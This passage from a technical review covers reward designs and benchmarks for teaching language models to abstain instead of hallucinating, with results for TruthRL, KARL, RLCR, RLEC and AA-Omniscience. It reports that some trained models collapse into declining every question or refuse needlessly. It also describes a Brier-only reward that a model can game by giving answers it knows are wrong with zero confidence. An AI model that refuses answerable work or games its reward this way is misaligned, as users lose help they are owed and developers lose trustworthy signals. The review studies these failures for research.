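| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without documents | 40% | 0.5 | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 39% | 0.5 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 23% | 0.5 | 83% |

Jha and colleagues' results fit the theory well. Granite's abstentions jumped just where the threshold passed its accuracy, while the more accurate Qwen-3-4B kept answering most questions at a threshold where Granite answered none. The logic-puzzle model that refused everything at λ = 20 also fits the theory. That penalty sets a threshold of 0.95, and the same model trained without a penalty got only 84% of puzzles right.

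But the first condition isn't enough to cause a collapse. If TruthRL's training questions resembled its test questions, the condition held when Llama had no documents, since the model got only 40% right. After training, it still answered 39% correctly, and its errors fell from 45% to 16%. It abstained on the remaining 45%, which is not a sign of collapse, because an ideal system that could answer 40% of the questions and identify which ones would abstain on the other 60%. The puzzle model trained at λ = 10 also had an accuracy below its threshold, but it recovered from near-total refusal within a few hundred steps.

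Training can also fail when λ = 1. *KARL* used TruthRL's three-way reward on Natural Questions and found that accuracy fell sharply early in training. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning, but this did not happen with batches of 128 or 256. Most of the groups that affect abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups always push the model toward abstaining. Whether a real model collapses thus seems to depend on ordinary training settings as well as on the questions and the penalty. A developer can easily detect a collapse by tracking, during training, the model's coverage on questions it is known to answer correctly.

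### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

One remedy is to reward an abstention only when the model seems not to know the answer. Wei and colleagues tried this with fixed labels, giving 1 point for abstaining on questions that the original model had missed in all 256 attempts. This change lowered TruthRL's score at λ = 1 from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

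KARL uses each new group of responses to judge whether a question is solvable. If at least one response is right, the question counts as solvable, so right answers earn 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use a reward based only on correctness. This mix keeps groups without right answers from pushing the model to abstain too often. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward.

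This reward contains no error penalty, but one can work out the threshold it implies. The calculation below isn't in the paper and ignores the division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight responses and the model answers with probability p. An answer earns 2q − 1 on average. An abstention earns 1 if none of the other seven responses is right, which has probability (1 − pq)⁷, and −1 otherwise. Answering is therefore better when

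q > (1 − pq)⁷.

For a model that nearly always answers, the threshold is about 0.2, equivalent to λ = 0.25. For a model that answers a tenth of the time, it is about 0.63, or λ = 1.7, and it approaches 1 as answers become rarer. The reward therefore encourages a cautious model to abstain even more, which may explain why the first stage is needed. Training with the new reward from the start produced 36.0% right answers on Natural Questions, compared with 42.7% after the full procedure. Using only the correctness reward in the first stage caused the opposite problem, as the model had stopped abstaining by the second stage and never started again.

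The table gives the results on Natural Questions. Each cell contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as percentages.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39, 55, 6 | 23, 45, 33 |
| Correctness-only reward | 56, 44, 0 | 37, 63, 0 |
| Three-way reward, λ = 1 | 35, 12, 54 | 12, 5, 83 |
| KARL | 43, 17, 41 | 26, 24, 50 |

For Llama, KARL scores higher than the three-way reward at any penalty below about 1.5. For Qwen, it does so only below about 0.75. At λ = 1, the Qwen model trained with the three-way reward, which abstains heavily, scores 6.8 points to KARL's 2.1. The paper ranks KARL far ahead for both models because its reliability score gives more weight to right answers the more a model abstains. KARL is a reasonable choice when needless refusals are a serious problem, but it gives the developer no direct way to set the balance between refusals and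 wrong answers.

### Training a confidence report instead

A more thorough remedy is to train the model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the system shows the answer only if c exceeds the threshold. The result is a selective classifier whose confidence score is learned through reinforcement learning.

The reward for the reported confidence c is usually based on the Brier score, 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the average reward changes with c at the rate 2(q − c), so the best report is c = q. For example, if q is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and reporting 0.9 earns 0.75. Because the model always answers, the rate doesn't contain the factor p(1 − p), and every question keeps providing information about whether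 the model was right.

When the Brier score is the only reward, a model can increase its reward on hard questions by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. If the model's reported confidence equals q, its probability of being right, its average reward is 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.84 at q = 0.2 but 1 at q = 0. Che and colleagues add α points for a right answer and prove that any α above 1 removes the incentive to give wrong answers. With α = 2, the average reward is 1.24 at q = 0.2 and 1 at q = 0. Damani and colleagues had already combined a reward for correctness with a Brier-style score in a method called RLCR, which uses a confidence that the model states in words.

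Che and colleagues trained this version with α = 2 on the mixture that had caused the collapse. They applied the same threshold of 0.82 to the reported confidence.

| Model | Coverage, start and end | Accuracy, start and end | Mean squared error of the report at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three runs | 47%, 78–81% | 43%, 69% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one run | 42%, 98% | not reported, 94% | 0.05 |

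Coverage rose where the three-way reward had driven it almost to zero. The smaller model's reports were still poor. Their mean squared error was 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 that would result from reporting 0.5 on every question. In a simulation with equal numbers of questions at q = 0.9 and q = 0.2 and a strong internal signal, the best possible policy answered 47% of the questions, the report-based system answered 44%, and the system trained to abstain answered none. At λ = 1, where answering everything gains points in that simulation, both systems reached the best possible score.

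Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite ranking on MATH. Their separately trained models matched an RLCR-style model when errors had no penalty and scored higher at every other penalty tested, especially the high ones. They argue that a reasoning model has to decide whether to keep working on a problem before it has an answer to rate, and training at a particular penalty can shape this decision. At most penalties, their experiment also didn't meet the first condition for collapse. The model got 88% of the problems right without a penalty, so answering everything would have lost points only at λ = 10, and only narrowly.

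The two results suggest that training a model to abstain can work well when it gets most training questions right and the developer knows the penalty, but that having it report its confidence is safer when its accuracy on those questions is low relative to the threshold. Reporting confidence also lets one model serve users with different penalties, since changing the threshold requires no further training.

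The reported confidence still has to track correctness. Che and colleagues used a small trained component to read confidence from the model's internal state instead of asking the model to write it in words. They cite evidence that stated confidence follows a model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness. The reward for low confidence also matters. When they simulated a Brier reward that stayed constant below a confidence threshold of 0.75, the learned confidence stopped at 0.7499 because changes below the threshold didn't affect the reward.

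## Stating the cost of an error in the question

A training reward can include a penalty for errors, but a user's question normally doesn't mention one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the penalty in the question, at least in the tests that developers use to compare models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026. The proposal follows from the paper's explanation of why language models guess.

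### Why guessing persists

The explanation starts with pretraining, which leaves a model that makes plausible errors about facts it never learned. Later training was supposed to stop the model from guessing, but it still guesses because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as a failure and developers choose between models by their benchmark scores.

The first step rests on a theorem about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data can predict. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

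The share of facts that appear only once in the training data estimates how many others are missing altogether, and the errors can concern those missing facts. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source would concern people whose birthdays were not in the data. A pretrained model imitates text that states dates confidently, so it answers these questions with a date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

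In full, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, E is the number of possible wrong answers and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate for birthdays is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that the bound is nearly tight. It describes a learner that remembers every fact it has seen and guesses at random on the rest, and this learner's error rate is close to s.

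The last term, δ, measures how far the model's output departs from the statistics of its training text. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, and its δ would be so large that the bound would not guarantee any. The theorem therefore applies to models just after pretraining, and may no longer apply once later training teaches them to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point when it rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

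Language models are known for inventing references even though most publications appear in many places in the training data, so missing facts don't explain every error. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

For the second step, they examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chat responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so a made-up answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

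Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and abstention hardly matters for some of them. IFEval, for example, checks whether a response obeys instructions about length and formatting. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every answer wrong and always reported zero confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

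There is less evidence for the third step. Google and OpenAI publish results on many of these benchmarks when they release a model, and Kalai and colleagues infer that the scores influence developers' choices of data, architecture and algorithm. They did not test whether models guess less when developers select them differently. As the previous section showed, reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness does remove abstention, but in that case the score directly controls the training.

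Kalai and colleagues' test of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA illustrates the incentive. They ran both models first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to guess when unsure. Each cell gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | Plain question | Told to guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0%, 20.8%, 63.2% | 21.8%, 76.7%, 1.5% |
| o4-mini | 20.6%, 76.8%, 2.6% | 20.2%, 79.3%, 0.4% |

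On the plain questions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.08. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more of every 100 questions and got only about 6 of them right, so about nine in ten of those abstentions had avoided a wrong answer. It also overtook o4-mini in accuracy, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining more often rather than from less knowledge. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't always stop a developer from choosing the model that abstains more.

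### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how errors and abstentions will be scored. For example, a question might end with an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) For a test of plain accuracy, the instruction would be to make a best guess.

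Their experiments use an equivalent rule that is easier to follow. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t, for example 0.75. Both rules have the same answer threshold.

Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks, and candidates know the rule in advance. Examples include India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. Researchers had also penalized language models for errors, but mostly in special tests for hallucination and without stating the penalty in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want to state it there and add it to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already care about.

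If each question states the penalty for a wrong answer, one model can be the best at every penalty, because it can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often will score better at high penalties and one that guesses often will score better at low ones. Kalai and colleagues call the ability to adjust to the stated penalty behavioral calibration. Testing it requires comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds, but the model does not have to report a probability.

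### The SimpleQA experiment

To see whether open rubrics would change a developer's decisions, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple error-reduction method on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers each question twice and checks whether its two answers agree. The system returns the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise.

The table gives average scores for four frontier models from late 2025 and earlier. Each cell shows the score without this consistency check, followed by the score with it.

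| Model | No rubric, λ = 0 | No rubric, λ = 1 | Open rubric, λ = 0 | Open rubric, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check lowers the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy falls from 0.49 to 0.42, although, judging by its scores, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject the check. With the rubric stated, the check improves every score. GPT-5's score rises from 0.50 to 0.51 with no penalty and from 0.18 to 0.30 at λ = 1.

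At λ = 0, errors carry no penalty and abstaining is pointless, so the improvement comes from having the model pick the better of its two answers instead. A developer who knew that a test measured plain accuracy could do the same without an open rubric. A hidden penalty also provides much of the incentive, since at λ = 1 the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 even without scoring information in the question. Unlike a hidden penalty, an open rubric lets a system be cautious on one test without losing points on another.

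At λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four models had negative average scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative average means that accuracy on the answered questions was below the answer threshold, which is 75% at λ = 3 and 90% at λ = 9. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

It is unclear which OpenAI model was used. The article lists GPT-5, but the notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, list GPT-5.2 with the same total cost to the cent. The comparison with and without the check is valid whichever model was used.

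### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues found a weaker response when they told 11 frontier models that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The questions came from GSM8K, the medical exam MedQA and the graduate-level science test GPQA. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Part of the difference from Kalai and colleagues' results may come from the questions, since models may be better at recognizing that they don't know an obscure fact than at detecting a mistake in their reasoning.

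A model can also abstain more often without responding to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested this using the rubric wording from the *Nature* paper, 1,000 factual questions, and 12 versions of four small open models from different stages of training. Adding one line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than 1 percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

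Some individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, provided its estimate of its chance of being right stays the same. One of the models broke this rule at some pair of thresholds on up to 40% of the questions.

These failures could have occurred because the models couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. To rule this out, the experiment showed each model its own answer to a question, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under the stated rule. The model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The models still averaged only 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

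*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also summarizes several earlier tests. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) put the penalty in the system prompt and found that the abstention rate hardly changed with it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, large models did abstain more at higher stated thresholds, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when told that 10% confidence was enough to answer. *I-CALM* (2026) found that models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. The results suggest that a prompt can easily change how often a model abstains, but that getting the model to apply a particular threshold is much harder.

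### Who sets the number

An evaluator can test several penalties, but a deployed system has to act on some view of how bad an error is. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this a "vague ranking" because it doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Any penalty above zero fits this ranking, so the confidence threshold for answering could be 1% or 99%.

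The ranking therefore doesn't settle many practical decisions. On the plain SimpleQA questions, the consistency check removes about 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers per 100 questions, along with about 10 right ones. The check is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.5, so two people who both accept OpenAI's ranking could disagree about whether to use it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports a "net score", which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This fixes λ at 1 and the threshold at 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold arguably better than zero but not appropriate everywhere, since some errors do more harm than others.

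The person asking can set a penalty or target in the prompt, but users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Tests without a rubric are closer to real use in this respect. If their scores fit each context, such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Lei and colleagues' *UtilityBench* attempts this.

Given this concession, a model could earn a good open-rubric score by abstaining correctly when a question states a penalty and guessing otherwise, and most users would still get guesses. Somebody has to choose a default for them. The company that runs a service is probably best placed to do this, because it knows more about the stakes than the model's developer and can put a target for all its users in the system prompt.

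According to the preprint, the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For tests, the preprint accepts thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary or even random, as long as the question states them. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model can follow a threshold, but it doesn't help a hospital or a law firm choose one.

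Tangermann's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a criticism of the proposal by Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who says the AI industry has no economic incentive to fix hallucinations. If he is right, developers would still have a commercial reason to let models guess even if benchmarks improved. OpenAI argues that errors are worse than abstentions and that developers should rework all the main evaluations, but this doesn't address what customers will pay for. The release of GPT-5-mini, which declined more than half of the plain SimpleQA questions, is some evidence against Xing's view. Those questions are unusually obscure, though, and a company might be less willing to let a model refuse the kinds of questions its customers ask every day.

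### First attempts to train one model for every target

Training might make a model follow a stated threshold if prompting alone doesn't. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the most direct method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training problem, they drew a confidence target t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and used the matching penalty of t/(1 − t) in the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME, a difficult high-school competition.

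The model's rates of abstention and error were about the same whatever target the prompt contained. It also abstained too often at t = 0, where it should always have answered, and often got fewer problems right than a model trained for correctness alone. Wu and colleagues concluded that changing the target from one problem to the next made the training signal too noisy.

They then trained the model to report its confidence and applied the target afterwards. The reward for this follows from the original problem. Suppose the system answers whenever the reported confidence c is at least t, and suppose all targets from 0 to 1 are equally common. After rescaling the rewards to lie between −1 and 1, the average reward over all targets is

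2cY − c²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This equals Y − (Y − c)², the reward used in RLCR. Training a model to report its confidence is thus equivalent to training it for every target at once.

Designers of a leaderboard that averages scores over several penalties still have to choose how much weight to give each one. Equal weights for all targets lead to the squared error above, while Wu and colleagues show that putting more weight on targets near 0 and 1 leads to a logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more heavily.

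Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with a stated penalty. They trained a single model on MATH with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and written in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with each higher penalty, but by only 8 percentage points in total, compared with 34 across models trained separately for each penalty. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall. The model trained on varying penalties seems to have largely ignored the changes and learned a policy suited to the average.

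### RLEC

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, published the first clear success in October 2026. They note an argument by Mohamadi and colleagues that a single model may lack the capacity to serve every risk preference, though the revised version of that paper calls the problem open. He and colleagues blame the training method instead. Their own method, RLEC, makes three changes to the one that Wu and colleagues used:

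1. It leaves out the division by each group's standard deviation. He and colleagues found that most groups of eight responses contained only one or two different rewards, and in such groups the division cancels the size of the penalty. Using groups of 16 didn't solve the problem.
2. It multiplies every reward at target t by (1 − t)ᵇ. This makes the rewards smaller at high targets but leaves the answer threshold at t, because it scales all three outcomes equally.
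3. It raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

The second change is needed because the original penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. If targets are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the average penalty is about 1.6. If they are spread up to 0.99, the average rises to 3.7, and a few extreme targets can then dominate training. The table shows how the exponent b affects the rewards for a right and a wrong answer, while an abstention always earns 0.

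| Target (t) | Right and wrong, b = 0 | Right and wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1, −0.11 | +0.9, −0.1 |
| 0.5 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| 0.9 | +1, −9 | +0.1, −0.9 |

At b = 0, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is nine times as large at a target of 0.9 as at 0.1. This gives the model a strong signal to treat the targets differently, but it makes training unstable. The abstention rate fluctuated sharply when He and colleagues kept b at 0 throughout. At b = 1, the gap is 1 point at every target, and the model hardly distinguished the targets when b stayed at 1. Increasing b gradually is a compromise, though it may not be essential. A constant b of 0.5 gave slightly better overall abstention results in the final tests, but the model took longer to separate the targets and solved fewer AIME problems.

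He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and questions about supplied passages. For some of the passage questions, they removed the relevant text from the passage, so the right response was to abstain. They tested the models on eight benchmarks. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with Wu and colleagues' method or with TruthRL's constant penalty hardly changed as the target rose.

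The smaller model still fell short of the highest target, reaching 81% instead of 90%. On these averages, it would lose roughly half a point per question at λ = 9, so declining every question would score higher. The larger model did much better. Its published shortfall, averaged over ten targets and pooled over all the questions, is 0.001, so it can't have missed any single target by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

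This measure is more lenient than the reward, whose expected value is highest when the model declines each question on which its chance of being right is below t. Like a cap on selective risk, the measure applies only to the average, so very safe answers can offset risky ones.

RLEC can also adjust to small changes in the target. On AIME problems, He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01, up to 0.95, beyond the training maximum of 0.90. Abstentions rose fairly smoothly, and wrong answers fell much faster than right ones.

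### A stated target or a reported confidence

He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, which reports a confidence that an outside rule compares with the target, t. The score in the table is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9 and pooled over all questions.

| Model and method | Accuracy when always answering | Average shortfall from target | Score |
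|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

For the smaller model, RLCR has the higher score but seems to miss its targets by much more. This shortfall is misleading because He et al. count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing. The shortfall is exactly 0.090, as it would be if RLCR declined every question at a target of 0.9 and met all the lower targets. It is the same on GSM8K, where the model got 93% of the problems right when it always answered. RLCR therefore missed the highest target because it refused needlessly, rather than because it was overconfident.

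For the larger model, RLEC does better on both measures, but its higher score comes mainly from three benchmarks. RLCR scores slightly higher on MATH, AIME, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The two methods' risk-coverage curves are also similar, so RLEC doesn't seem much better at identifying which answers are wrong. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

In practice, RLEC gives finer control than RLCR. The RLCR model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a target of 0.85 had the same effect as one of 0.9. RLEC also doesn't need a rule outside the model to decide when to abstain. But a confidence report lets a developer apply any number of targets to one response, whereas the RLEC model has to generate a new response for each target.

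RLEC's response to the target may also depend on the wording of the prompt, since He and colleagues used the same wording in training and testing. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained to follow stated thresholds stopped abstaining when the prompt contained one extra line. It also didn't consistently follow thresholds that weren't in its training data. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its decisions often didn't match the rule it had learned from.

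The clearest failure of RLEC is on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of SimpleQA questions. When the models had to answer every question, the smaller one got 4.8% right and the larger one 8.3%. Their average shortfalls from the target were 0.38 and 0.37. A model whose answers were right only 8% or 9% of the time at every target would have about the same shortfalls. Models trained with RLEC scored better than models trained only for correctness because they abstained more, but the answers they gave were still nearly all wrong.

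He et al. attribute errors on such questions to missing knowledge, which leaves few right answers for a confidence target to separate from wrong ones. This explains why the models got so few questions right, but not why they kept answering. A model that knows almost none of the answers should decline almost every question at a target of 0.9. The training data may be a better explanation, because the models learned from it to notice when a solution was doubtful or a passage lacked the necessary text, but it contained no questions that they had to answer from memory alone.

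## What tests of abstention measure and what they find

RLEC taught two models to abstain on doubtful mathematics questions, but hardly at all on questions about facts they had never learned. A test with only one kind of question would have missed either the success or the failure. Scoring also matters, because some measures improve when a model declines questions it could have answered.

SimpleQA Verified (a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions) and AA-Omniscience test for missing knowledge. Every question has a known short answer, and a grader counts right, wrong and declined replies. AbstentionBench focuses on questions that have no definite answer as asked.

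| Questions | What the results show | Result for a model that declines everything |
|---|---|---|
| Known short answers | How often the model is right, is wrong or declines | No errors and no right answers |
| No definite answer as asked | How often the model abstains when it should | Perfect |
| A mixture of the two | Also how often it declines answerable questions | Perfect on one part, zero on the other |
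| Declined questions, asked again with refusal ruled out | How many refusals were needless | Everything the model knows counts as withheld |

Only the last design identifies needless refusals, because the other counts don't show which declined questions the model would have got right.

### How the counts become scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, runs a test called AA-Omniscience. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and three other domains (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models under test get no documents or tools, and a grading model labels each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

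The main score, now called the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This sets the error penalty λ at 1 and the answer threshold at one half. Partly correct answers and abstentions both score zero.

SimpleQA's usual summary is more lenient toward guessing. It is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If c is the first share and Φ is coverage, this works out to

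F = 2c/(1 + Φ).

Answering one more question raises a model's F-score, F, if the answer's chance of being right is above F/2. A model with an F-score of 0.5 therefore gains by answering any question it has more than a 25% chance of getting right, as it would with a penalty of λ = 1/3. For a model with an F-score of 0.2, the threshold is only 10%, so the F-score encourages guessing most in the lowest-scoring models.

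### Why the "hallucination rate" is not selective risk

AA-Omniscience also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it abstained on or answered only partly correctly. Selective risk instead divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all answers the model gave.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model therefore answered 37% of all questions wrongly, which is 86% of the 43% it did not get right. It declined or only partly answered the other 6%. Its selective risk, the share of its full answers that were wrong, was 37 out of 94, or about 39%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page at the time listed a net score of 20, which matches 57 minus 37.

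The rate is easy to misread. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* states that the model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That figure is 86 divided by 57, but the two percentages have different denominators. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or 0.65.

The table compares GPT-5.5 with two rivals from April 2026 and an older, smaller model. For the two rivals, Artificial Analysis gave the net score and hallucination rate, which determine the other columns. Accuracy is (net score + hallucination rate)/(1 + hallucination rate), with both written as fractions. Selective risk here counts partly correct answers as declined.

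| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 30% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 29% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% | 20 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate and the highest selective risk. It declined most of the questions it didn't answer correctly, but it answered so few correctly that most of its answers were still wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe it as more reliable than models of similar accuracy, which is right in that it made fewer errors. But when it did answer, it was wrong more often than GPT-5.5.

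### The strongest models of late 2026

A model can raise its net score by answering more questions correctly or by abstaining where it would have answered wrongly. Replacing one wrong answer in every 100 questions with a right one adds 2 points, while replacing it with an abstention adds 1. Changes in the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions therefore show roughly where a gain came from. These are net changes, so individual questions may have moved in either direction.

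| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 38% | 3% | 92% | 40% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 19% | 19% | 51% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 25% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, revised test | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% | 67 |

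For the first two rows, the hallucination rates at maximum effort and the rise of 4 percentage points in accuracy come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The rows are also based on an assumed net score of 43 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, which is Artificial Analysis' figure for the next setting down. On these numbers, 4 of the 19 errors removed per 100 questions became right answers and 15 became abstentions or partly correct answers. About two thirds of the 23-point gain therefore came from abstaining more, and the model did not give fewer right answers overall.

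Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, abstained less than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 93.4% of the questions and had a higher accuracy than Fable 5, but also a higher hallucination rate. Its shares of right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the two models tie at a penalty of λ = 1, and Fable 5 scores higher at any larger penalty.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the revised test. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, well above Fable 5.1's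 results on the easier version. Fable 5.2 declined or partly answered about the same share of questions as Fable 5.1, so nearly all the gain seems to come from knowing more.

At a very high penalty of λ = 9, Fable 5.2 would still lose 29 points per 100 questions, so it would score higher by declining them all. Its break-even penalty is about 6.6, compared with 1.5 for GPT-5.5.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the revised test, at 4%, so each can have answered at most 4 of every 100 questions wrongly. Neither has one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither can have an accuracy above about 65%. If Gemini 4 Argon got half of the questions right, it would have answered about 2% wrongly and would overtake Fable 5.2 at λ ≈ 3. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is not among the published leaders on the three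 measures.

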